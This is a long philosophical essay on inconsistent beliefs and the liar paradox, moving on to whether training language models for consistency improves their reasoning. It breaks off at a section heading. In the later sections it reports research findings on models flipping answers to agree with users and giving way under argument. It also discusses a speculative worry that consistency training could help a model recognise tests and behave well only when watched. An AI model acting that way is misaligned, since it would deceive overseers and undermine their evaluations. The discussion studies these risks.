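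Harman answered that logic describes what follows from what, not what anyone should come to believe. The distinction matters here because an argument supports its conclusion only if we have reason to think its premises are all true, and this person knows that hers are not all true. So the proof that the moon is made of cheese, though valid, gives her no evidence about the moon, and she can say so without changing her logic.

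The objection has some practical force, because she needs some way to tell which inferences rely on the inconsistency. Paraconsistent logics are the most developed attempts to provide one, and using one would not commit her to believing that some contradictions are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialetheism* (1998) points out that logicians also use these logics to handle inconsistent databases, legal codes and works of fiction.

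Harman treated the preface and the liar as examples of the same thing, but the preface author's credences are coherent, and she has no reason ever to change her mind. A person who is highly confident of classical logic and of every instance of the truth rule has incoherent credences. She is excused because the repair has drawbacks and she doesn't know how to make it, so she will no longer be excused if she finds a good solution. Until then, like someone puzzled by the sorites, she can accurately report the conflict and say that she doesn't know which assumption fails.

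### An inconsistent concept of truth

Philosophers have looked for the faulty assumption for over two thousand years, and some suspect that the problem is the concept of truth itself. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's interpretation, Tarski thought the ordinary notion was incoherent and needed a scientifically respectable replacement. His replacement was a hierarchy of languages. The first has no word for "true", the second has one that applies only to sentences of the first, and so on. As a result, nobody can write the liar sentence L in any of them.

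Charles Chihara defended the diagnosis in 1979 with a story about a club called Secretary Liberation. A person may join if and only if she is the secretary of a club she may not join. The rule works well for years, until the club hires a secretary who works for no other club. She is eligible if and only if she is not. Nobody would search for a hidden mistake in the reasoning or ask whether she is really eligible. The rule is inconsistent, and no one had noticed because the case had not come up. Chihara thought our conventions for "true" are inconsistent in the same way.

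The comparison shows persuasively how a useful rule can be inconsistent, but a club can vote to change its rules, and it is less clear who could change the rules for truth. Eklund thinks we can keep the word "true" as it is, despite its conflicting principles, just as he thinks we can keep "heap".

Kevin Scharp thinks we should replace the concept of truth, at least for theoretical work. In *Replacing Truth* (2013), he proposes splitting it into two concepts, each of which obeys only half of the truth rule. If S is descending true, then S. If S, then S is ascending true. An ordinary sentence is either both or neither. Suppose the sentence "This sentence is not descending true" were descending true. Then what it states would hold, so it would not be descending true. It is therefore not descending true. Since that is what the sentence states, it is ascending true. But we can't infer that it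 is also descending true, so the argument ends without a contradiction.

Scharp's pair of concepts is consistent, and a logician could adopt it. Tarski's hierarchy is also consistent, though Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, repeats the standard complaint that ordinary speakers have a single word "true" and apply it to everything anyone says. Neither proposal shows, or is meant to show, that the ordinary concept was consistent all along.

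Richard Kimberly Heck, in *A Liar Paradox* (2012), gives a reason to doubt that any consistent account could keep what people want from the ordinary concept. Heck's argument needs only two principles, which seem even weaker than the truth rule:

- It is never the case both that S and that "not S" is true.
- It is never the case both that not S and that "not S" is not true.

Let S be "L is true". Then "not S" is "L is not true", which is L itself. The first principle rules out "L is true and L is true", so L is not true. The second rules out "L is not true and L is not true", so it is not the case that L is not true. These conclusions contradict each other, and the argument uses neither excluded middle nor reasoning by cases. Heck concludes that we will have to live with the paradox one way or another.

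A philosopher who accepts that the concept of truth is inconsistent need not have inconsistent beliefs. She believes that some instances of the truth rule fail, and that people who have learned the word "true" feel drawn to accept them anyway.

### True contradictions

Graham Priest accepts the derivation as far as step 4. In *The Logic of Paradox* (1979) and *In Contradiction* (1987), he argues that the proof shows that L is both true and not true. Unlike the preface author, a dialetheist like Priest holds inconsistent beliefs because he thinks that all of them are true.

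He has to stop before step 5. *Notes to Liar Paradox* (Beall, Glanzberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the logic he uses to Florencio Asenjo, who published it in 1966, though Priest made it popular and named it LP. In LP a statement may be only true, only false, or both true and false. Negation swaps truth and falsity, so the negation of a statement that is both is also both. An "or" statement is true if at least one half is true, and false if both halves are false. An argument is valid if its conclusion is at least true whenever its premises are.

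We can check the usual proof of explosion line by line. Let A be "L is true", which Priest considers both true and false.

| Line | Statement | Status in LP |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | A | Both |
| Premise | Not A | Both |
| From the first line | A or the moon is made of cheese | Both |
| From the second and third lines | The moon is made of cheese | Only false |

The third line is true because A is true. The last step fails because its premises are true but its conclusion is not. It uses a rule called disjunctive syllogism, which allows us to infer B from "A or B" and "not A". The rule normally works because "not A" rules out A, but when A is both true and false, "not A" is true without ruling out A.

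Losing this rule is a real drawback. If someone knows that her keys are in her coat or on the table, and sees that they are not on the table, she uses the rule to conclude that they are in her coat. Priest answers that true contradictions are rare, so we can go on relying on the rule wherever we have no reason to suspect one. This is sensible, but it makes an inference that seemed purely logical depend on a judgement about the subject matter.

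Oddly, LP also keeps every statement of the form "not both A and not A" true. Priest therefore accepts that all contradictions are false and that some are also true. Field told Marshall that Priest both agrees and disagrees with Williamson's claim that no contradiction is true. Field thinks their real dispute is about how to regulate reasoning, since Williamson requires people to accept the results of disjunctive syllogism and Priest does not.

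Jc Beall's *Spandrels of Truth* (2009) defends a narrower version. Priest finds true contradictions in several places, including motion and conflicting laws, but Beall thinks they arise only from the word "true", which he regards as a device that finite speakers need for generalising. It lets a patient who trusts her doctor say "Everything he told me is true" instead of repeating each of his claims. A language with such a device also has sentences like L as an unintended by-product, just as a row of arches leaves gaps, called spandrels, between them. On this view physics, history and arithmetic contain no contradictions, so classical reasoning is safe in all of them.

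One reply from classical logicians is that if "not A" does not exclude A, it is unclear how a dialetheist can disagree with anyone. Priest answers that rejecting a claim is a separate act from accepting its negation, so he can reject "the moon is made of cheese" outright. This lets him express disagreement in conversation, but he still has no sentence whose content rules the claim out.

A more serious difficulty is a paradox named after the logician Haskell Curry, which doesn't involve "not". It uses the sentence "If this sentence is true, then 1 = 0". Suppose the sentence is true. Then what it states holds, so if it is true, 1 = 0. We have supposed that it is true, so 1 = 0. This shows that if the sentence is true, then 1 = 0. But that is what the sentence states, so it is true, and 1 = 0. A dialetheist cannot accept this conclusion, because it is a plain falsehood rather than a contradiction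 that he might contain, and the same argument would prove any other falsehood. He must therefore weaken the logic of "if" as well, and that part of his solution does not come from admitting true contradictions.

Williamson's objection is about how much we would lose overall. He argues that classical logic has served mathematics and science extremely well and the truth rule has no comparable record, so if we have to give up one of them, it should be the truth rule.

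### Revenge

The best argument for dialetheism is that rival solutions to the liar paradox have serious problems. They usually give L some new status, which one can then use to construct a new liar sentence. Philosophers call this problem revenge, and Scharp discusses it in *Alethic vengeance* (2007).

In the simplest case, which began this section, someone says that "This sentence is false" is neither true nor false. But if L is neither, then it is not true, which is what L says. Someone who adopts a hierarchy of truth predicates has to say that nobody can express the thought "This sentence is not true at any level", although it seems clear.

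Restricting the truth rule keeps the theory consistent but leaves its defenders in an awkward position. In classical logic, if the rule fails for L, then either L is true and things are not as it states, or things are as L states and it is not true. A theorist who chooses the second option asserts that L is not true. Since that assertion is L itself, she is asserting something she says is not true. She doesn't contradict herself, because she has given up the rule that would produce a contradiction, but this is a strange thing to say about her own considered view.

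Field instead keeps the truth rule and restricts excluded middle. He rejects both "L is true" and "L is not true". This differs from saying that L is neither, because rejecting a statement doesn't commit him to its negation. To describe L's status, he adds an operator, "determinately", and can say that L is not determinately true. Describing a new liar, "This sentence is not determinately true", then requires "determinately determinately", and the series continues into infinite numbers. He told Marshall that revenge needs a sharp boundary between the sentences that are in order and those that are not, and that no stage of the series provides one. He treats vague words similarly, though he thinks the case for changing logic is weaker there and the disadvantages greater, since vagueness is everywhere.

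This may be the best consistent answer to revenge that keeps the truth rule in full, but Field can never give a single account of what is wrong with all the defective sentences. A dialetheist can easily say that they are both true and false. But he has to accept that "This sentence is only false" is only false and also true, so his "only" excludes nothing. Each of these positions gives up something that seemed obvious before we considered L, and each still has defenders among specialists.

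### A sentence about one's own confidence

Retreating from full belief to credence removed the conflict in the lottery. It doesn't always help with sentences like the liar. Consider the sentence P, which concerns a woman named Alice:

P: Alice's credence in P is below 0.5.

Such cases can be realistic. Campbell-Moore adapts an example by Hilary Greaves in which Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. Alice is bad at hiding how confident she is, so she will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 0.5.

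Suppose that Alice's credences are coherent, that she understands what P means, and that she is always certain what her credences are. There are two possibilities.

- Her credence in P is 0.5 or more. She is certain of this, so she is certain that P is false, and her credence in P must be 0.
- Her credence in P is below 0.5. She is certain of this too, so she is certain that P is true, and her credence in P must be 1.

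Both are impossible, so no coherent credence fits. Andy Egan and Adam Elga suggested in 2005 that in cases like the promotion, Alice should refuse to believe that her confidence and her prospects are linked in this way. That might be reasonable when the link depends on a boss, but in a formal language the link between P and Alice's credence can be a theorem of arithmetic, and to follow their advice she would have to doubt arithmetic.

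Even half of this self-knowledge can lead to a contradiction. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) assumes only that whoever is certain of something is certain that she is certain of it. Take the sentence "Alice is not certain of this sentence". If Alice were certain of it, she would be certain that she was certain of it, and therefore certain that the sentence is false, which is incoherent. So she is not certain of it. But this argument proves the sentence, so if she is certain of whatever she can prove, she is also certain of it.

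In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), Michael Caie concluded that a rational person's credences may have to be incoherent. On the philosophers' directory PhilPeople, he describes his target as the claim that coherent credences best serve the aim of representing the world accurately. The usual argument for that claim compares how close two sets of credences are to the truth in each possible case. Caie objects that when Alice changes her credence in P, she also changes whether P is true. According to Campbell-Moore, Caie thinks Alice should judge a set of credences only by how accurate it would be if she had it.

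The table applies this test with the Brier score, adding the penalties for P and for its negation.

| Credence in P | Credence in "not P" | Is P true? | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Yes | 2 |
| 0.49 | 0 | Yes | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No | 0.25 |

The last row has the lowest possible penalty, and its credences add up to 1.5. The best coherent pair, 0.5 and 0.5, has twice the penalty.

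Campbell-Moore replies that a test with this result also has results that nobody should accept. It can require different credences in logically equivalent sentences. Alice does best, for example, with a credence of 0.5 in P and 0 in "P and P". If negative credences are available, the best credence by this test is sometimes negative. The test's results also depend on how we measure accuracy, since the Brier score and the plain distance from the truth favour different sets of credences.

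Her most telling example is "Alice's credence in this sentence is at most 0.5". Under Caie's test, Alice should have a credence of exactly 0.5, which would make the sentence true. But if she knew her own credence, she would be certain that the sentence was true. Caie had argued for giving up coherence partly because it conflicts with self-knowledge. This example shows that his test conflicts with self-knowledge too, so giving up coherence does not avoid the problem.

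Campbell-Moore argues that the problem lies in what Caie's test measures. Following Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein, she distinguishes how accurate Alice would be if she adopted a credence from how accurate that credence is given how things are now. Alice can do well on Caie's test by arranging the world so that her credences come out accurate, but credences are supposed to fit the world as it is. This seems right, and it removes the argument for a total of 1.5. However, it still leaves Alice without a stable credence in P. If her credence is 1/3, then P is true, and the most accurate credence is 1. Once she moves to 1, P is false, and the most accurate credence is 0. If she then moves to 0, P is true again.

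Betting does not help to choose either. If Alice's credence in P is 0.5 or more, a bookmaker can sell her a ticket at that price that pays $1 if P is true, and it will pay nothing. If her credence is lower, he can buy the same kind of ticket from her for less than 50 cents, and she will have to pay him $1. Since every credence in P guarantees a loss, Campbell-Moore concludes that Alice should not bet according to her credences here.

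Campbell-Moore's own solution, in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015), assigns some sentences a range of probabilities instead of a single number. If Alice's credence in P is the whole range from 0 to 1, it is neither definitely below 0.5 nor definitely not, so nothing pushes her to change it. The ordinary laws of probability must be changed to apply to such sentences, so this solution still departs from coherence, though more cautiously than Caie's. Bowen reaches a similar answer in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (2021), arguing that a rational person should suspend judgement about such a sentence.

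Alice could also give up perfect self-knowledge. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market, in which traders buy and sell tickets that pay $1 if a statement is true. Every day there is a new sentence of the form "The market's probability for this sentence today is below 0.8". Eventually, the market's probabilities for these sentences settle so close to 0.8 that no trader can tell whether they are above or below it. To the traders, each sentence looks 80 per cent likely to be true, so about 80 cents is a reasonable price for its ticket.

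In the same way, Alice could have a credence in P extremely close to 0.5 and be unable to tell whether it was above or below. This is probably the most realistic answer for humans, since nobody knows their own credences to many decimal places. This answer fails when the sentence is about a number she has to write down, such as "The number you write down as your credence in this sentence is below 0.5". Under the Brier score, her best answer is exactly 0.5, with a penalty of 0.25, but as soon as she writes it, she can see that the sentence is false.

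## The case for rewarding consistency when training models on philosophy

Most inconsistencies in language models' answers don't involve paradoxical sentences like Alice's. A model may state a credence of 0.6 in a claim in one conversation and 0.6 in its negation in the next. People who want to reward consistency think such faults are common, and that a program can catch them even on questions where nobody knows the right answer.

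### Agreeing on relations without agreeing on answers

One of Oesterheld's examples comes from Newcomb's problem. A player can take either a closed box or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. Philosophers have argued for decades about which choice is right. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out, and is usually thought to favour taking only the closed box. If it does, a model should be at least as confident that taking only the closed box is right as it is that the theory is correct. Opponents of the theory can accept this requirement too, because it depends only on what the theory implies.

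Such checks also give a lower bound on a model's error rate. Suppose a model answers yes to both a question and its negation in 20 per cent of pairs. At least one answer in each of those pairs is false, so at least 10 per cent of all its answers are false, even if the tester can't tell which ones. This calculation assumes that exactly one statement in each pair is true, which is doubtful for the liar paradox and perhaps for borderline cases, but not for most questions.

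Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, conclude that if a model answers a set of questions inconsistently, we should not trust its reasoning about them by default. They care about conceptual reasoning because they hope AI will help reduce the risks of advanced AI, and much of that work depends on arguments that experiments can't check. Their benchmark, ACCoRD, contains nearly 14,000 consistency checks of 18 types. Models wrote all of them, and the researchers checked and approved 567 by hand.

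Every check in ACCoRD applies to probabilities or preference rankings, not yes-or-no beliefs. So the author of the 300-claim book would pass, because her credences are coherent.

### Whether consistent models judge arguments better

A reward for consistency will improve a model's philosophy only if consistency is correlated with good reasoning. Oesterheld tested this on LMCA, a collection of 560 texts that each defend a position, with 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rated the arguments on several dimensions, including strength and correctness. People can often agree on how good an argument is even when they disagree about its conclusion, as the research group Epoch AI explains. But the experts do not agree perfectly, and LMCA's creators estimate that even an ideal model's ratings would have a correlation of only about 0.85 with the experts' ratings.

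Oesterheld had models reword the arguments slightly, and approved 398 of the rewordings by hand. He then had each model rate the original and the reworded version 20 to 40 times, and took the squared difference between the two average ratings as the basic measure of inconsistency. Ratings vary by chance, so the averages will differ a little even if the rewording has no effect. He therefore subtracted the amount that chance is expected to add to the squared difference. If the ratings have a variance of 0.04 and there are 20 for each version, this is (0.04 + 0.04)/20, or 0.004. He also divided by how much the model's ratings vary across the whole collection, because otherwise a model that gave every argument the same rating would look perfectly consistent.

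The table gives the correlation between this measure and the model's error rate in ranking the arguments. A positive number means less consistent judges made more mistakes.

| What Oesterheld compared | Correlation | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| 32 models, without one outlier | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| The models with the outlier included | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 116 prompts for GPT-5 Nano | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 105 prompts for Haiku 3 | 0.03 | 0.78 |

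The outlier was a version of Qwen3 that was about ten times as inconsistent as the next worst model. It matters much less if we compare only the models' ranks, where the correlation is 0.35 with it and 0.36 without it. A bigger problem is that a more capable model may be better at both tasks without one causing the other. A commenter on Oesterheld's post, whose team had studied reworded questions, expected this to explain much of the result.

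The test with GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, avoids that problem because it uses the same model throughout. Oesterheld varied the instructions and examples in the prompt, and a setting that controls how random the output is. He considers this test more important because choosing the most consistent prompt is a crude form of training for consistency.

The link he found there is real but weak. At a correlation of 0.24, differences in inconsistency account for about 6 per cent of the variation in errors. The true link may be stronger, because his measurements of both were very noisy, which weakens correlations. But Haiku 3, an older Anthropic model, showed almost no link, and he cannot collect more data on it because Anthropic has retired it. GPT-4.1 Nano, another small model, was among the most consistent, so consistency is not enough to make a model a good judge of arguments. None of these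 tests involved training a model to be consistent, which the proposal requires.

Cooper and colleagues later combined ACCoRD, LMCA and a test of decision theory into a single index. Scores on it have risen steadily since late 2024, though general progress could explain this too. The researchers do not report how closely a model's consistency correlates with its skill at judging arguments.

### A guarantee about accuracy

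One argument for coherent credences does not depend on any correlation. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation. The table compares the total Brier penalty across both statements for this pair, and for a more lopsided pair, with the total for the nearest coherent credences.

| Credence in the claim | Credence in its negation | Penalty if the claim is true | Penalty if it is false |
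|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.28 |

The coherent pair does better whether or not the claim is true. In general, if the two credences add up to 1 + *e*, subtracting *e*/2 from each reduces the total penalty by *e*²/2 either way. Here *e* is 0.2, so the penalty falls by 0.02.

We can plot a credence in a claim and a credence in its negation as the two coordinates of a point in a square. The perfectly accurate point is the corner (1, 0) if the claim is true and the corner (0, 1) if it is false. The coherent pairs lie on the straight line between these corners. Moving any other point to the nearest point on the line brings it closer to both corners. Because the Brier penalty is the square of the distance to the accurate corner, the move lowers the penalty whether the claim is true or false.

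Joel Predd and colleagues proved a general version of this result in 2009. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends it to testers who check only some of the relations between statements. Moving a model's credences to the nearest ones that pass those checks also reduces the squared error in every possible case. This is useful because checking for full coherence quickly becomes too hard for any computer as the number of statements grows.

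No other set of beliefs dominates the preface author's 301, but every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is certain to do better, as long as the truth of the statements doesn't depend on the credences, unlike in Alice's case. A penalty that applies only to incoherent credences can therefore be well justified without penalizing the preface author.

The guarantee covers only the nearest coherent credences. A model with credence 0.6 in both a claim and its negation could instead become coherent by moving to 0.9 in the claim and 0.1 in its negation. If the claim were false, this would raise the model's total penalty from 0.52 to 1.62. Training for coherence can therefore make a model more or less accurate, depending on which coherent credences it adopts.

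### Where models' inconsistencies come from

Most of the inconsistencies that researchers have measured in models are unlike those of the preface author or of someone who has looked for a solution to the liar paradox and found none she can accept.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models to forecast a stock's next daily return from the previous 60. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, combined these to form 14 events, and asked about each event in a separate conversation. In one bad case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to a small change in either direction. The last number should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two. If tickets that pay $1 when an event happens are priced at these probabilities, a trader who buys one on each of the first two events and sells one on the third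 makes about 3 cents whatever the stock does.

The researchers score a model by the largest profit per ticket that a trader could guarantee in this way. The score is also the smallest number *x* such that changing each credence by no more than *x* could make them all coherent. The most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, had an average score of 0.002, so its credences typically needed to change by no more than about 0.2 percentage points. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.199, or about 20 percentage points.

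Irrelevant details made GPT-OSS-120B much less coherent, sometimes by a factor of ten. A note from the user that her gut feeling was "around 70%" did the most damage, but even a remark that she had drunk coffee that morning, or that her phone battery was at 70 per cent, had a significant effect. Randomness was not the main cause, since 95 per cent of the model's answers were the same on all five attempts. When the researchers asked about all 14 events in a single question, the incoherence almost disappeared.

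No defender of rational inconsistency would excuse this kind of inconsistency. The conflicts involve as few as two or three statements, and the credences themselves break the laws of probability. Someone who changed her forecast after hearing an irrelevant detail about a phone battery would not say she was respecting her evidence. The model also had no reason to keep the incoherent credences, since it gave coherent answers once it considered the events together.

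Andrews and Sarkar also found that the more coherent models were more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. That is much higher than Oesterheld's correlations, but the same doubt about general capability applies, and predicting stock returns is very different from doing philosophy. The models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence, with average Brier penalties between 0.197 and 0.216. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still inaccurate, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent.

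Philosophical arguments can also make models change their answers. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) tests this with PPT-Bench, a set of 90 questions. In one, the model first considers whether its commitment to avoiding harm is a stable value, then reads an argument, based on Daniel Dennett's theory of consciousness, that any such commitment is a story constructed after the fact. Another model judged whether the answer had changed. Nemotron 3 Super weakened or abandoned its position on 23.3 per cent of the questions and Ministral 8B did so on 86.7 per cent, though no model completely abandoned its position on more than 12.2 per cent.

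The researchers then gave four of the models another argument. Llama 3.3 moved back towards its original position in 47 per cent of cases. Nemotron, which had been the steadiest at first, moved further from its own in 31.6 per cent of cases.

These results are harder to interpret than the stock forecasts because an argument, unlike a phone battery, can be a good reason to change one's mind. A model that becomes less sure of a moral claim after meeting a serious argument against moral facts may be reasoning well, but PPT-Bench counts this as giving way. Two people also labelled 30 of the answers for the paper, and they agreed only 70 per cent of the time on whether the model had given way. The results are good evidence that models differ greatly in how easily arguments change their answers, but not that most of the changes were mistakes.

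### Imitating authors who disagree

Some inconsistency may arise because developers first train language models to predict what people have written. Suppose half the authors in the training data believe insects are conscious and half believe they are not. The believers write 80 per cent of their texts in a literary style and 20 per cent in a technical style, and the others do the reverse. A literary text therefore has an 80 per cent chance of being by a believer, and a technical text has a 20 per cent chance.

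A model that imitates these authors perfectly will have a credence of 0.8 that insects are conscious when the question is in a literary style, and 0.2 when it is in a technical one. A trader can use the technical style to buy a ticket from the model for 20 cents that pays $1 if insects are conscious, then use the literary style to sell it back for 80 cents. The trader makes 60 cents whether or not insects are conscious.

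Dragonevskiy proves in general that if the correlation between belief and style is *ρ*, the perfect imitator's two credences are (1 + *ρ*)/2 and (1 − *ρ*)/2, and the trader's profit is *ρ*. The model is coherent within each style. When *ρ* is 0.6, for example, it gives the claim 0.8 and its negation 0.2 in one style, and the reverse in the other. More data of the same kind does not remove the inconsistency between styles, because it only makes the imitation more exact.

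Dragonevskiy accepts that style is evidence about what an author believes, but denies that this excuses the model, because the style of a user's question is not evidence about whether insects are conscious. The user wanted to know about consciousness, and the model instead predicted what someone who writes like the user would say. Dragonevskiy argues that only a training term that compares a model's answers across styles can close the gap, and later trained models with such a term.

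That claim is too strong for some subjects, because training against known answers would also teach a model to ignore style. But philosophical questions have no known answers, and comparing a model's responses across styles is the obvious replacement. The theorem explains a tendency that models have after the imitation stage, but developers then train them further, so it does not predict how any finished model will behave. It also does not settle what the common credence should be, since a credence of 0.2 in both styles would satisfy the trader as well as 0.5 or 0.8.

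Imitation can also produce conflicts between answers to different questions. Suppose three authors rank three tennis players from tallest to shortest. The first ranks them Ann, Beth, Cho, the second Beth, Cho, Ann, and the third Cho, Ann, Beth. Each author is consistent. But two of the three say that Ann is taller than Beth, two that Beth is taller than Cho, and two that Cho is taller than Ann. A model that sided with the majority on each question would give three answers that can't all be true. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma.

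### Learning from one's own conclusions

Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, tested whether models have this problem and whether they can overcome it. They simulated 120 groups of 5, 15 or 25 authors, with each author ranking some of 200 items consistently, and trained a small language model on 101,000 short texts from each group. The texts were in an artificial language that could express only which of two items ranked higher.

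For statements on which most authors had expressed a view, the models' credences closely followed the share of authors who agreed. Some models violated the rules of ranking in up to one in five of the three-statement groups that the researchers sampled. Models trained on groups of authors whose combined views were more inconsistent tended to be more inconsistent themselves, with a correlation of 0.54.

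The researchers then trained each model on its own writing, using a procedure based on reflective equilibrium. At each of 600 steps, the model wrote short texts starting from statements it was confident of, and a program selected the best-scoring texts and trained the model on their sentences. The original authors' texts had often drawn conclusions, such as "A is above B, B is above C, so A is above C", and the model had learned to do the same. Sometimes it wrote a sentence in which it had a low credence. Training on that sentence raised the credence, bringing it closer to what followed from the model's other views.

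In groups of 15 authors who disagreed strongly and stated only some of their views, self-training reduced the violations from roughly 15 per cent to under 4 per cent. Further training on the original texts brought no comparable improvement. The researchers never rewarded consistency directly. They had the model work out what its views implied, and this made it more consistent. That method is much closer to what philosophers do than penalising conflicting answers.

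However, the measure of inconsistency is stricter than probability requires. It counts a violation whenever the two lowest of three conflicting credences add up to more than 1, while coherence requires only that all three add up to no more than 2. Someone who knew nothing about the tennis players except what the three authors said might reasonably have a credence of 2/3 in each majority view. Those credences are coherent, like those about the race between Anna, Ben and Carla, but they fail this test because the two lowest add up to 4/3. Some of the improvement may therefore have consisted of giving up reasonable uncertainty.

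The changes in the models' confidence fit this suspicion. In most cases, self-training first made their credences less extreme and then gradually more extreme, sometimes beyond the level of agreement among the authors. Betz and Richardson think the increase may be justified, because more confidence can be warranted after a model has reasoned through its views. Their simulation has no correct ranking, though, so it cannot show whether the new views were closer to the truth.

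Self-training also leaves out part of reflective equilibrium, which asks a person to respect her starting judgements as well as make them fit. Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun include this in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021). Their formal model scores a combination of judgements and principles on three qualities, and adds the scores with different weights:

total = *a* × account + *s* × systematicity + *f* × faithfulness

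Account measures how well the principles support the current judgements. Systematicity measures how much a few simple principles explain, and faithfulness measures how close the current judgements are to the original ones. The reasoner adjusts the principles to suit the judgements, then the judgements to suit the principles, and repeats this until neither step raises the total of the three scores.

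In a simplified example, a principle supports three of a person's four original judgements and contradicts the fourth. If she keeps all four, she scores 0.75 for account and 1 for faithfulness. If she reverses the fourth, she scores 1 for account and 0.75 for faithfulness. She should reverse it only if *a* is greater than *f*, so a person who gives more weight to her starting views should keep the conflict, at least until she finds a better principle. A consistency penalty with no term for faithfulness would always favour removing the conflict.

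### Writing consistency into training

Pres and colleagues propose a general objective that could include such a counterweight. Developers normally score a model's answers one at a time, which doesn't let them detect a conflict between two answers that each look reasonable. The paper's example is a model that changes its answer to agree with whatever opinion the user has expressed, a fault that developers can find only by comparing conversations.

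In the simplest version of their proposal, training maximises

*L* + *λC*

where *L* is the usual score for individual answers, *C* is the average score for consistency, which is 0 when every set of answers fits and −1 when none does, and *λ* is the weight given to consistency. Suppose one way of answering has an *L* of 0.80 and is inconsistent on 20 per cent of sets, and another has an *L* of 0.78 and is inconsistent on 5 per cent. With *λ* at 0.1, the totals are 0.78 and 0.775, so training favours the less consistent model. With *λ* at 0.5 they are 0.70 and 0.755, and it favours the more consistent one.

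This is the soft form of the objective. The hard form accepts only models that meet the consistency requirement exactly. Ordinary training usually cannot enforce that, so a developer would have a program discard inconsistent answers while the model is in use. A third form finds the consistent set of answers closest to the model's current answers and trains the model towards it. In practice, researchers usually have the model produce many answers, keep the sets that fit together, and train on those. Like faithfulness in the formal model, this favours small changes to what the model already says.

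One objection that Pres and colleagues consider is that their proposal only moves the difficulty, because someone still has to define consistency for each kind of question. They answer that recognising a conflict between two answers is usually much easier than writing good answers, and that current models can do the checking. This is convincing for reworded questions and sums of probabilities, but philosophers sometimes disagree about what follows from a view. Oesterheld's example assumes that evidential decision theory recommends taking one box, but the philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the 1980s that, properly applied, it recommends taking two. A check that relied on Oesterheld's assumption would penalise a model for agreeing with Eells.

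Pres and colleagues also concede that training for consistency could make a model rigid in tasks where the context should affect the answer, and they leave the question of when this happens to future experiments. They also note Africa and Mani's finding that consistency training can increase a model's tendency to agree with users, which is one of the faults it targets.

Their most speculative objection is that the simplest way for a model to give matching answers across thousands of situations may be to develop a stable representation of what it is and how it usually behaves. Such a model might be better at recognising when its developers are testing it, and at behaving well only then. Pres and colleagues reply that a model that describes its own behaviour reliably should be easier to oversee. That would help only if the training covered descriptions of the model's behaviour as well as answers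 about philosophy, because an overseer can't learn anything about the model's intentions from two matching answers about insects.

Pres and colleagues want training to target particular kinds of inconsistency that cause known failures, such as giving different answers when a question is reworded. They do not think language models should be perfectly consistent. The soft form can also tolerate an inconsistency if removing it would lower *L* by more than the gain in consistency. That protection depends on *L* rewarding the conflicting views, and an open philosophical question may have no correct answer on record for *L* to reward.

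## Would a penalty make models settle open paradoxes too early?

A consistency penalty applies when a model's answers conflict, but it doesn't indicate which answer is wrong. Other factors determine which answer the model changes, and on an open philosophical question those factors may have little to do with the truth.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher used the name "aporetic cluster" for a small set of statements that each look plausible but cannot all be true. The four statements about justification form one, and so does the short form of the sorites. The problem of free will can be stated as a cluster of three:

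1. Earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything people do.
2. Nobody could act freely if earlier events and the laws of nature determined everything people do.
3. People sometimes act freely.

Any two of these can be true together. Some philosophers accept the first two and deny that anyone acts freely. Libertarians accept the last two and deny that everything people do is determined. Compatibilists reject the second.

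### The cheapest way out

Suppose a model has credences of 0.70, 0.68 and 0.62 in the three theses. These credences are coherent, and they add up to 2, the maximum for a minimal inconsistent set of three. The model is therefore certain that exactly one thesis is false but far from sure which, with a probability of 0.30 for the first, 0.32 for the second and 0.38 for the third.

Suppose a tester asks for yes-or-no answers. A model that answers yes to any thesis it gives a probability above 0.5 will answer yes to all three and incur the penalty. Suppose also that the rest of its training rewards answers the model rates as likely, so that a yes to the first thesis scores 0.70 and a no scores 0.30. The table shows the score for each set of answers before the penalty.

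| Answers | Total | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to all three | 2.00 | No |
| No to the third only | 1.76 | Yes |
| No to the second only | 1.64 | Yes |
| No to the first only | 1.60 | Yes |

The consistent option that lowers the expected score least is to deny the third thesis, that people sometimes act freely. Saying yes to all three theses guarantees two correct answers. Denying the third gives a 38 per cent chance of three correct answers and a 62 per cent chance of only one, which lowers the expected number of correct answers by 0.24. Any penalty larger than 0.24 therefore gives the denial the higher expected score, even though the model still assigns a 62 per cent probability to people sometimes acting freely.

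Training a model only on those of its answers that are consistent with one another, as Pres and colleagues describe, can have the same effect. Suppose the model answers each question independently, and answers yes with a probability equal to its credence in each thesis. About 30 per cent of its sets of answers will then contain a yes to all three theses, and the developer will discard those sets. In the remaining sets, the model answers yes to the first thesis 57 per cent of the time, to the second 55 per cent and to the third 46 per cent. One round of filtering has changed its usual answer on free will from yes to no without anyone giving it an argument for the change.

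### What decides which thesis goes

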